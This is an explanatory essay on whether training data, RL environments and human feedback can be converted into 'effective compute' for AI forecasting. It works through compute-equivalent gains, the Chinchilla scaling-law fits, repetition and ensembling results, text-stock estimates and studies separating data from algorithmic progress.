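# Data, Training Environments and Human Feedback in AI Progress, and Whether They Can Be Counted as Effective Compute

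## What effective compute is, and what converting data into it would require

Effective compute is the raw computation used to train an AI system, multiplied by a factor for how well the software used that computation. A developer with few chips and excellent methods can therefore have as much effective compute as one with many chips and poor methods. Forecasters use it to estimate how fast AI might improve once AI systems carry out AI research themselves. But training also requires text, practice tasks, expert judgement and, for some skills, contact with the physical world. If computation can substitute for those inputs, forecasters can keep using a single number. Otherwise, a forecast may show AI improving rapidly when developers are waiting for data.

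Most large language models go through two kinds of training. In the first, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the errors. The size of the errors is called the loss. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in the run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

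In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program that runs the model's code, another model, or a person. An RL environment consists of the task, a setting in which the model can act on it, and the grader. The model's attempts serve as its training material, but it can only practise tasks for which someone has built an environment.

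### The compute-equivalent gain

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, defines effective compute as training compute times a "compute efficiency gain", and counts both better algorithms and better data as sources of that gain. Its forecasting tool, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, uses investment and hardware prices to estimate how much "physical FLOP" a developer can afford in a given year, then adjusts that figure for algorithmic progress to get "effective FLOP".

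To put a size on the adjustment, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model by the old method with compute C, as efficiently as that method allows, and record how well it performs.
2. Train a model with the same compute C, add the new technique, and record the new performance.
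3. Estimate C′, the compute the old method would have needed to perform that well.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 60% on an exam using the old method and 70% using the new one, and that the old method would have needed 5 × 10^24 FLOP to reach 70%. The compute-equivalent gain is 5, and the developer's effective compute is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, in units of the old method. If the developer doubles its physical compute, effective compute doubles to 10^25 FLOP. The model should then perform like one trained by the old method with ten times the original compute.

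Davidson and colleagues warned that a gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute. Many techniques are narrow, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, while extra pretraining tends to help with all kinds of tasks. They ran no experiments of their own and relied on figures from other people's papers. They could often establish only a lower bound, and they had little confidence in any single estimate.

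### Why forecasters want one number

Effective compute is most clearly useful in models of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI accelerates its own progress by improving AI software, without additional hardware. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, simulate a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, more labour yields more software progress, and software progress yields better AI. They hold compute constant and make research labour proportional to the level of software, so the current level determines research output, which determines the next level. Because hardware is fixed, the level of software and effective compute move together, and a single variable describes the whole loop. The modeller still has to decide how quickly improvements get harder to find, but doesn't need to specify what they are.

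Earlier models in which hardware also grows calculate effective compute the same way, as software efficiency times training compute. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate AI research, describes two of them, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE. Both split research into many tasks and forecast how much effective compute it takes to automate them. That automation improves software efficiency, which raises effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

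This accounting doesn't count data separately. Davidson and Houlden define software as every source of progress other than additional compute, so it includes data as well as algorithms. The AI Futures Project's model doesn't separate the two either. The project acknowledges that the model implicitly assumes progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms, though in practice data could be more or less of a bottleneck than that. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, guesses that modelling data explicitly would lengthen timelines a bit, at least where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data (training data produced by a model).

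Researchers don't have to measure software progress with a single number. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates separate growth rates for "effective parameters" and "effective data", then combines them into growth in effective compute. Combining them makes sense for language models because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

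*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) treats effective compute and effective data as separate budgets for image recognition. Later models used compute more effectively, but algorithmic improvements had no discernible net effect on the effective data budget. Measuring effective compute alone would have missed this difference. The pattern may differ for language models. Epoch AI reports that a decomposition of language model progress attributed most of the gain to data efficiency, but the error bars were very wide and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

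### A conversion that always works

In one sense the conversion is easy, and reinforcement learning research has already done it. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) addresses the problem that game scores don't rise smoothly with training. In StarPilot, a shooting game, the model earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 more for finishing the level. It takes some skill in aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. The paper therefore replaces the score with "intrinsic performance", the minimum compute that a reference family of models needs to reach the same score. On that scale, the best models lie on a straight line against compute by definition.

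A developer could do this conversion for any input. Suppose a company adds a million worked solutions from mathematicians to a 10^24 FLOP training run, and the resulting model matches the test score that the reference method achieves with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The solutions were worth 2 × 10^24 FLOP by this measure. That figure is correct, but it is only the test score expressed in FLOP. A reader can't infer from it whether a second million solutions would add as much, or whether the model could do the research that a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP of ordinary training could do.

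*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the limitation explicit: intrinsic performance by definition can't answer how well a model will perform at a given compute budget, though it can help with how to allocate the budget. On allocation, Hilton and colleagues did find something that could have turned out otherwise. Across the games they tried, intrinsic performance I followed, approximately,

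I^(−k) = (a/N)^m + (b/E)^n

where N is the number of parameters, E the number of interactions with the environment, and the other letters positive constants fitted to each game. With unlimited interactions the size of the model sets the limit, and with an unlimited model the interactions do. Here the restatement in compute earns its keep, because it brings out a regular trade-off between two inputs.

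An effective compute figure is useful for forecasting only if it predicts something beyond the score used to calculate it. That is hard even for compute itself. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that ten times more effective compute raises ability by about one standard deviation, with big error bars. The estimate draws on evidence such as the results of OpenAI's early reasoning models in programming contests and on a mathematics exam. A different approach, based on the correlation between brain size and IQ in people, gives perhaps two to six standard deviations for ten times the training compute. A forecaster who converts data into effective compute faces this uncertainty and also has to estimate the exchange rate, which is the amount of extra compute that would have had the same effect as the data.

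### Four conditions for conversion

What would a useful conversion have to satisfy? The literature has no agreed test. The following four conditions are one way of ordering the problem, put together from difficulties that researchers have run into separately:

1. Finite exchange rate: some amount of extra compute would have the same effect as the input.
2. Stability: the rate doesn't vary much with the task, the scale of training or the reference model.
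3. Composition: when a developer combines several gains, they multiply to the joint gain.
4. Reproducibility from compute: AI can make more of the input using compute and software, so two developers with equal effective compute go on to progress equally fast.

Converting data into effective compute requires at least a finite exchange rate, which may not exist. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that if a method's performance levels off, no amount of compute brings it up to a better method's level, and the compute-equivalent gain is undefined (informally, infinite). Published figures often can't rule this out. The largest gain in the survey by Davidson and colleagues is "more than 3,900", for instruction following by InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human demonstrations and preferences. Because that figure is a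 lower bound, the rate could be 5,000, or there could be no finite rate.

The answer also depends on how developers may use the extra compute. Davidson and colleagues assume that it goes into further training on the same broad mix of text. If a developer could instead use it to generate new practice problems, a result that no amount of further training on that mix could achieve may become possible with enough compute.

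The evidence on stability is worse. The same survey finds that fine-tuning (further training after pretraining) on carefully cleaned scientific text improved results as much as using about 5 times the compute on science and engineering benchmarks, and more than 67 times on mathematics benchmarks. InstructGPT's training was equivalent to more than 130 times the compute on some language benchmarks other than instruction-following, but did not help on many others. An average over tasks would depend on which tasks were included, and forecasting automated research requires the conversion rate for research tasks in particular.

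The compute-equivalent gain from a software improvement can also depend on scale. On a graph of capability against training compute, the improvement shifts the line to the left, and the gain is the size of that shift. It is the same at every scale only if the old and new lines are parallel. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing the LSTM, a network design common in language models before 2017, with the Transformer, which replaced it. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient than the LSTM at a fairly high loss and 29 times more efficient at a lower loss.

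This follows from their fitted curves. After subtracting a floor that no model can get below, loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the Transformer, where C is compute. Setting the two losses equal shows that the factor by which the Transformer cuts the compute needed grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is now the LSTM's compute. Every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore nearly doubles the gain. The experiments used models of under 30 million parameters, so any estimate of the gain at the scale of current systems is an extrapolation.

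The choice of reference model can matter even more. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network runs for each token. The series gains about 63% a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs, but shows no growth when measured against ordinary Transformers of the same size, because its advantage over them stays at a factor of 2.

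A forecaster could still use a conversion rate that changes with compute if they knew how it changed. Gundlach and colleagues treat the efficiency gain as a function of compute, f(C), where earlier work used a single multiplier. But software efficiency is then no longer independent of hardware. A software intelligence explosion assumes that training compute hardly grows, so gains that depend on growing compute would not occur.

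If gains compose, a forecaster can multiply a gain from data by a gain from algorithms, and by physical compute, without testing every combination. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether gains from changes to the network and the training recipe compose. Multiplying the separately measured gains between the LSTM and a modern Transformer predicted a joint gain of 21.7×, but the measured joint gain was 7.9×. For the later refinements to the Transformer alone, the predicted gain was 3.55× and the measured gain was 1.33×. They suggest that the parts of a training recipe suit one another, so reverting one part loses more than that part contributes on its own.

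These experiments show that multiplying the separate gains from algorithms can overstate their joint gain severalfold. None of them varied the data. Multiplying might be more or less accurate when data and algorithms both change, and finding out would take experiments that vary both.

### Two laboratories with the same effective compute

Reproducibility requires more than the other conditions do because it concerns what happens after the measurement. Two imaginary laboratories, Archive and Method, each train a model with 10^25 FLOP, in a world where exchange rates are finite and stable and gains multiply perfectly. Archive has bought a large stock of worked problems from specialists, which multiplies its effective compute by 10. Method uses ordinary data but has found a training algorithm that gives the same gain. Both have 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, and their models perform equally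 well on every test.

Now suppose both laboratories hand their research over to their models and buy no more chips. Method's AI researchers look for the next algorithm by running experiments in the data centre, and they can reuse the same data in each one. To repeat the kind of gain that got it this far, Archive needs harder problems, written by specialists who work at human speed and may be too few. If Archive's model can write the problems itself, the laboratory keeps pace. Otherwise Archive has to switch to looking for algorithms, and it may be in a better or worse position than Method to find them.

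It isn't clear which laboratory would end up ahead. Archive hasn't found the algorithm that Method uses, but it might find it quickly or read about it. Method could hire the same specialists as Archive. But a forecast based only on effective compute would predict the same progress for both, which would be right only by luck. The AI Futures Model avoids this problem by assuming that data progress keeps pace with algorithmic progress, which rules out laboratories as lopsided as these.

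Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one, causes a similar problem in practice, and Epoch AI points out that it fits poorly with the definition of effective compute. Suppose nobody has yet trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can distil the best existing model into a smaller one and reach nearly the same capability with far less compute, which appears to be a large efficiency gain. But the gain depends on having that model to copy, so it doesn't help the developer surpass the model using 10^25 FLOP of its own.

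Effective compute does not have to be reproducible for comparing two finished models. But forecasters of an intelligence explosion use it to calculate the next step of growth from the present one, which only works if two laboratories with the same effective compute have the same prospects.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Data" covers several things that may fare differently under these conditions. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson uses a division that he credits to Herbie Bradley:

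- Data quantity is more of the same: more encyclopedia articles, or more coding environments at the difficulty the developer already has.
- Data quality means better examples of the same skills. Experts might write out step-by-step solutions to difficult problems, or engineers might build harder coding environments. Simply filtering out poor text counts as well.
- Data coverage concerns knowledge and skills that the existing data doesn't contain, such as how to operate the machines in a factory.

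More data of the kind a model has already trained on is the most promising candidate for a finite exchange rate with compute. The model has already seen examples of everything the extra data would teach, so a developer can ask how far a larger model or longer training makes up for having fewer examples.

The main worry about data quality is reproducibility. Davidson describes a rough "human-quality ceiling", the best data that developers can get from human experts and from things people have made, such as complex software. Developers can reach that ceiling by extracting quality that already exists, but going beyond it requires AI to construct better examples than any it has seen, which Davidson thinks is possible but harder.

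Gaps in coverage make it doubtful that a finite exchange rate exists, though some gaps are much wider than others. One of Davidson's examples is a developer that has plenty of finished financial models in Excel but no record of how anyone built them. With enough compute, an AI system might work backwards from the finished spreadsheets to a plausible sequence of steps, and check that the steps lead to the same result. If nobody has recorded the operation of a factory machine, the dataset contains no finished product to work back from.

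## How much compute can replace missing text

A developer that runs short of text can still train a larger model on the text it has. How much extra compute that takes depends on how the loss responds to the size of the model and to the amount of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured both by training more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text. They summarised the results in a formula, usually called the Chinchilla scaling law after the model they built to test their conclusions:

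L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the results.

- E is the loss of an ideal predictor. Nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty, so some loss remains however good the model is.
- A/N^a is the penalty for having a model of limited size. It shrinks towards zero as the model grows.
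- B/D^b is the penalty for having trained on a limited amount of text, and it shrinks towards zero as the text grows.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the compute.

### Matching the loss with a larger model

Suppose a developer would like k times as much text. If it had the text, the data penalty would fall from B/D^b to B/(kD)^b, a gain of (B/D^b)(1 − k^(−b)). To get the same gain from the text it already has, the developer must enlarge the model from N to some N′ that satisfies

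A/N′^a = A/N^a − (B/D^b)(1 − k^(−b))

The number of tokens stays the same, so compute rises by the factor N′/N. The left side is always above zero. If the right side is zero or negative, no model is large enough, because the developer would have to remove at least as much loss as the model's limited size was causing.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP. With the published constants, the penalty for limited size is 0.083 and the penalty for limited text is 0.179. A second trillion tokens would cut the text penalty to 0.148 and double the compute. To get the same improvement without more text, the developer would have to cut the size penalty by 0.032, from 0.083 to 0.052 after rounding. That would take a model of about 284 billion parameters and 4.06 times the original compute. The second trillion tokens would therefore roughly halve the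 compute needed for the same improvement.

In this formula, the size penalty shrinks as the model grows, while the gain from doubling the text stays the same. At about 1.2 trillion parameters, the whole size penalty is 0.032. A developer with a model that large and 1 trillion tokens can't make up for the lack of a second trillion by enlarging the model. The exchange rate is no longer finite, so the first of the four conditions for conversion fails.

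The same thing happens with the 70-billion-parameter model if enough text is missing. An infinitely large model trained on 1 trillion tokens would only match a 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 9.4 trillion.

### How far the answer depends on the constants

These figures are sensitive to how the formula is fitted. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data for 240 of the original training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart, then refitted the same formula. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. Part of the difference came from rounding in the original paper. The rest came from a fitting program that stopped too early, which Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed.

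The table applies both sets of constants to the model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. Each row shows the multiple of the original compute needed to reach the loss that more text would have given.

| Text to be matched | Compute if the developer has the text | Larger model on 1 trillion tokens, original constants | Larger model on 1 trillion tokens, re-estimated constants |
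|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion tokens | 2× | 4.06× | 2.15× |
| 4 trillion tokens | 4× | 32× | 4.7× |
| 8 trillion tokens | 8× | 5,900× | 10× |
| 16 trillion tokens | 16× | no amount is enough | 23× |

With the re-estimated constants, a larger model is almost as good as more text for the first doubling, and still a tolerable substitute at 16 trillion tokens. The limit for replacing a second trillion tokens rises from 1.2 trillion parameters to about 4.6 trillion. Rounding also affects the results considerably. Using the original exponents to four decimal places (0.3392 and 0.2849) lowers the first figure in the third column from 4.06 to about 3.2.

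The two fits disagree so much because they imply different optimal ratios of tokens to parameters for a fixed compute budget. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, as Besiroglu and colleagues point out, although Hoffmann and colleagues used 20 when they trained Chinchilla. The new constants imply about 20. The model in the example has 14, which is a severe shortage under the original fit and a mild one under the new fit. Near the optimal ratio, about 1% more parameters make up for 1% fewer tokens, and total compute stays the same. The further a model falls below that ratio, the more parameters it takes to replace each token.

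The re-estimate is the better guide, since it fits the data more closely and agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods, but it is still imprecise (the standard error on B is 1,293). Under either fit, the limit at trillions of parameters is an extrapolation, because the original runs went up to only about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on held-out runs from the same dataset and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted ones grew. A forecaster can trust the general pattern, that replacing text takes more and more compute, much more than the location of the limit.

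Both columns also assume that the developer trains on each token once and spends extra compute only on adding parameters, but neither restriction is necessary.

### Reading the same text again

The simplest alternative is to go over the text more than once. Each complete pass is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some of them for as many as 1,500 epochs, to measure what repeated text is worth. They assumed that each repetition loses a constant fraction of its value, which leads to a formula for the equivalent amount of fresh text:

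D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass. The constant R* sets how quickly repeated text loses value, and its estimated value is about 15.

By this formula, a second pass over the same text counts as 97% as much fresh text, and four passes are equivalent to about 3.7 times the unique text. The experiments support this. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens. By the formula, 16 passes are equivalent to about 10.5 times the unique text, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16 times.

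Repetition changes the worked example a great deal. A developer with 1 trillion tokens needs about 2.03 passes to match 2 trillion fresh ones, which takes only about 2% more compute than a single pass over 2 trillion. Matching 8 trillion takes 10.4 passes, or 30% more compute than a single pass over 8 trillion. Matching 16 trillion is impossible, because the equivalent amount of fresh text approaches that figure but never reaches it.

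Increasing passes and parameters together gives the best results. With only 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues found the lowest loss at 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes as balanced single-pass training would use. This cut the loss by more than half but used about 7,000 times the compute. Extra parameters lost their value faster than extra passes, so a developer short of text gets more from adding passes somewhat faster than parameters.

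However, the formula overstates the value of heavy repetition because it assumes that another pass never does harm. A model eventually starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else, which is called overfitting. The runs with 44 epochs overfitted, and the formula greatly underestimated their loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) proposes a different formula, in which repeated tokens count in full but also add a penalty for overfitting. The penalty grows more than proportionally with both the number of repetitions and the size of the model relative to its unique text, so larger models tolerate less repetition. A forecaster who measured the gains from a larger model and from more passes separately, and then multiplied them, would overstate the combined gain.

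The value of a repeated token also depends on the stage of training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines fine-tuning on long worked solutions to reasoning problems. For the same number of training steps, many passes over 200 examples improved a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning more than one pass over a much larger set. A figure for repetition in pretraining therefore can't be assumed to apply to later stages.

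### Data efficiency when compute is unlimited

If overfitting is what stops a developer from spending more compute on the same text, preventing it should raise the limit again. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text if compute were unlimited. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens of web text, a tiny amount by current standards, to train models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

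They first tuned the ordinary approach of adding parameters and passes over the data, but it stopped improving early. The model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. They then changed two things.

The first was regularisation, which means any restraint that discourages a model from memorising. They used weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero, and found that the largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this restraint, the loss fell smoothly as models got bigger. The fitted curve levels off at a loss of 3.43, against 3.75 for the best model trained the ordinary way.

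The second was ensembling. They trained several models separately on the same text, starting each from different random values and showing it the text in a different order, and averaged their predictions. Together, three models of 300 million parameters did better than the regularised approach would with a single model of infinite size. One explanation, from earlier theoretical work, is that a single model tends to settle on one of several useful features of the text, while separately trained models pick up different ones. Using both larger models and more of them gives an estimated limit of 3.17.

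To express this as data, Kim and colleagues calculated how much text the ordinary approach would need to reach the same loss.

| Approach, with 200 million tokens | Largest setup they trained | Estimated limit with infinite compute |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy regularisation | 2.09× the text | 2.29× the text |
| Regularisation and ensembling | 3.75× the text | 5.17× the text |

The 5.17 figure comes from successive extrapolations, first to infinitely many models and then to infinitely large ones. The 3.75 figure comes from five trained models of 1.4 billion parameters each. The ordinary approach in this comparison already repeats its text as often as is useful, so both gains are in addition to the gain from repetition.

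Training those five models at the paper's usual ensemble settings takes roughly 10^20 FLOP, about ten thousand times as much as one balanced pass over the same 200 million tokens. Running five models instead of one also takes much more compute, though much of the extra is avoidable. A single 300-million-parameter model trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

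Nobody knows whether any of this holds at the scale of a frontier model. Repeating the exercise with up to 1.6 billion tokens left the advantage about the same, and the fitted curves predict that it would persist with more. But 1.6 billion tokens is about 1/600 of the trillion in the worked example.

They also report a 17.5-fold saving in data from a test closer to current practice, in which they continued training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Much of that saving came from changes other than ensembling. The single model used settings from an earlier paper, which gave 30.6% with only 4 billion tokens. Changing the batch size (the number of examples per training step) and repeating the text raised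 that to 35.8% before any ensembling. Better settings might also have helped the model trained on 73 billion tokens.

*NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a public benchmark run by Q Labs, sets the task of learning as much as possible from 100 million tokens, with no limit on compute. In March 2026 Q Labs reported that an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, trained on those tokens had matched a standard model trained on 1 billion. That is a tenfold gain in data efficiency within a few weeks of the benchmark's start. It isn't directly comparable with the factor of 5.17, because the baselines differ. The ensemble has 180 parameters per token, whereas a balanced run would have one parameter for every 20 tokens.

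These results suggest that the limit in the Chinchilla formula depends on the training recipe, not on the text itself. Researchers have moved it several times by finding better recipes. That makes data efficiency a kind of software progress, which AI researchers could in principle speed up. But each recipe they have measured still levels off as compute grows. With infinite compute, Kim and colleagues' best recipe would get about as much from 200 million tokens as the ordinary approach gets from a billion, so no amount of compute would let it match what the ordinary approach gets from 2 billion.

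### How much human text there is

How soon developers need such recipes depends on how much text people have written. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes low-quality text and already allows for training on the rest several times. They expected, with 80% confidence, that developers would start training on the full stock between 2026 and 2032.

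Their central date is 2028, when they expected training runs to reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP. They assumed that developers balance parameters and text for the lowest loss. Many developers instead use a smaller model and more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. If developers train a model on 5 times the balanced amount of text for its size, the stock lasts until 2027. At 100 times, it would have lasted only until 2025.

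Researchers have revised such dates before. In 2022 Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues projected in *Will we run out of ML data?* that developers would exhaust high-quality language data before 2026. Two findings pushed that date back. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to be at least as useful as books and scientific papers, which multiplied the estimated stock of good text by 5. The results on repetition multiplied it by another 2 to 5.

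After training on the full stock of text, fixed at 300 trillion tokens, developers could still make progress by using more compute to train larger models. Using the original Chinchilla constants, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could deliver as much improvement as about 100 times more compute would with unlimited text, before the gains level off.

Better data efficiency would also delay the shortage of text, though perhaps not by much if compute keeps growing. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of web text grows by 3%. In a balanced run, the amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, so demand for text doubles every year. A recipe that learned as much from one token as current recipes learn from five would therefore postpone the shortage by a little over two years. If compute stopped growing,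 as in models of a software intelligence explosion, demand for text would not rise in this way, and the same recipe would postpone the shortage for much longer.

The estimate covers only public text written by people. Private messages, text written by models, images and video might each add to the supply.

### What a lower loss leaves out

All of these exchange rates treat two models as equal if they have the same loss. Loss is an average over all the text in the corpus, so two models can have the same loss but have learned different things. In the worked example, one developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens and another trains a larger model on 1 trillion. If the formula is right, the two models predict text equally well on average. But the second trillion tokens may include the only description of some chemical process. The larger model, which wasn't trained on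 that description, would then be worse at predicting text about the process and slightly better at predicting other text.

The average loss also barely reflects rare knowledge. A test corpus of 1 trillion tokens might include one repair manual of 10,000 tokens. If a model learns the manual, and its loss on those pages drops from 3 to 1, its average loss falls by 0.00000002. Doubling the text in the worked example lowered the loss by 0.032, more than a million times as much. A manual that isn't in the corpus has no effect on the measured loss. Even a model that reached E, the lowest possible loss, would be a perfect predictor only of the kind of text in the corpus.

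A lower loss still tends to go with greater ability. Kim and colleagues chose their recipes by loss alone and ran benchmarks only at the end, when their best ensemble beat their best ordinary model by 9% on average across three tests of basic science and everyday physical reasoning. But greater ability doesn't fill the widest gaps in coverage, such as how to run the factory machine whose operation nobody has recorded.

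Another experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues shows that adding a different kind of text can have a different effect from adding more of the same. They replaced part of a model's English training text with Python code, keeping the total at 84 billion tokens. Because loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different kinds of text, they compared scores on 19 language tasks. Up to half of the training data could be code with no drop in the average score, so by that measure code was a fair substitute for English. On two of the tasks, however, scores jumped as soon as any code was added. One of these tasks tests reasoning about simple stories, and Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that code may have taught the model to keep track of how a situation changes over a long passage.

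## How better training data is credited as saved compute

Most estimates of software progress don't separate better data from better algorithms. Researchers work out how much of the improvement in AI models is due to extra compute, and attribute the rest to software.

### How researchers estimate software progress

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that the score depends on training compute in this way:

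S = k log F + b

S is the capability score and F is training compute. The constant k sets how much a model gains from extra compute, and b covers everything else that makes one model better than another.

The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that shared the same algorithms and data. Only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough published results, and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

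This calculation does not identify what raised b, so it cannot distinguish a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) from a better selection of web pages. The result is also sensitive to k. Using Llama 2 alone gives about 4× a year, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20×. Ho and colleagues use the same k throughout, which assumes that a software improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

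Anson Ho, the paper's first author, collected this and other estimates in a 2026 review for Epoch AI. The others come from Scher; Whitfill, Snodin and Becker; and the 2024 study of language models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed, per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95% interval) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3× | 2× to 40× (95% interval) |
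| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), main method | 6× | 2× to 50× (95% intervals across model families) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), direct observation | 10× | 2× to 400× (spread of estimates) |
| Scher (2025), overall judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× (80% interval) |

These figures mostly describe pretraining, because developers publish little about the compute they use afterwards. Ho's best guess for all training is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

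Ho doesn't trust any single number much. The 2024 study assumed that all developers have equally good software at a given moment, and Whitfill has argued that this could have inflated the growth rate by as much as nine times. Other estimates track how much compute it takes to reach a fixed score, but they often rely on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, it would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million. Ho still thinks a rate of several times a year is plausible, because results from different methods are all consistent with it.

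### Millidge's argument that the remainder is largely data

At 10× a year, six years of progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of a million. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and Ho doubts that changes in network design between them could explain a gain of that size. One explanation he finds plausible is that most of the gain came from better data. He thinks the researcher Beren Millidge has made the best argument for this.

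In a 2025 essay, Millidge argued that forecasters should divide AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, because calling everything except compute "algorithmic" obscures what drove it. By his account, Llama 2 and Qwen3, a later model from Alibaba, have practically the same architecture and training setup, yet Qwen3 does far better on benchmarks. Its developers trained it on a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice material that resembles what the benchmarks test, whereas Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Millidge expects that Llama 2 would still do better on subjects that nobody measures, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

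He also pointed to how much developers spend on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-made training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers as far as he could tell. Developers would be unlikely to pay that much for data that didn't improve their models.

Millidge presented this as a judgement from experience, without detailed evidence. The comparison of Llama 2 with Qwen3 doesn't isolate data quality, because Qwen3's training set was also bigger. Spending on data shows only that developers value it, possibly because it adds skills that no amount of ordinary text would teach. Ho's doubt comes from several studies that tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data or on the outputs of larger models, and still found very fast progress. But he also notes that models kept improving over the past year although training compute grew little, which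 better data would explain more easily than gains that depend on scale.

Millidge proposed testing whether newer data or newer training recipes contributed more by using a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe to train models on data from each year, with the same compute for every run. He would have bet heavily that the data mattered more.

### Seven years of recipes and corpora

In September 2026 the technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published a larger version of this experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose one published training recipe and one public corpus, then trained models with combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Each recipe covered the optimiser, the network's design, and the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters.

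The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, starts from scrapes of the whole web and keeps only the text selected by a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model.

Patel and Han used five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. For each budget, they tried several splits between parameters and tokens and kept the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same corpus. They then tested the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain over a reference model.

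| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year (one standard deviation) | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 1.51× (1.45× to 1.57×) | 12.0× |
| Recipe | 1.24× (1.19× to 1.29×) | 3.7× |
| Both | 1.57× (1.49× to 1.65×) | about 15×, by compounding the yearly figure |

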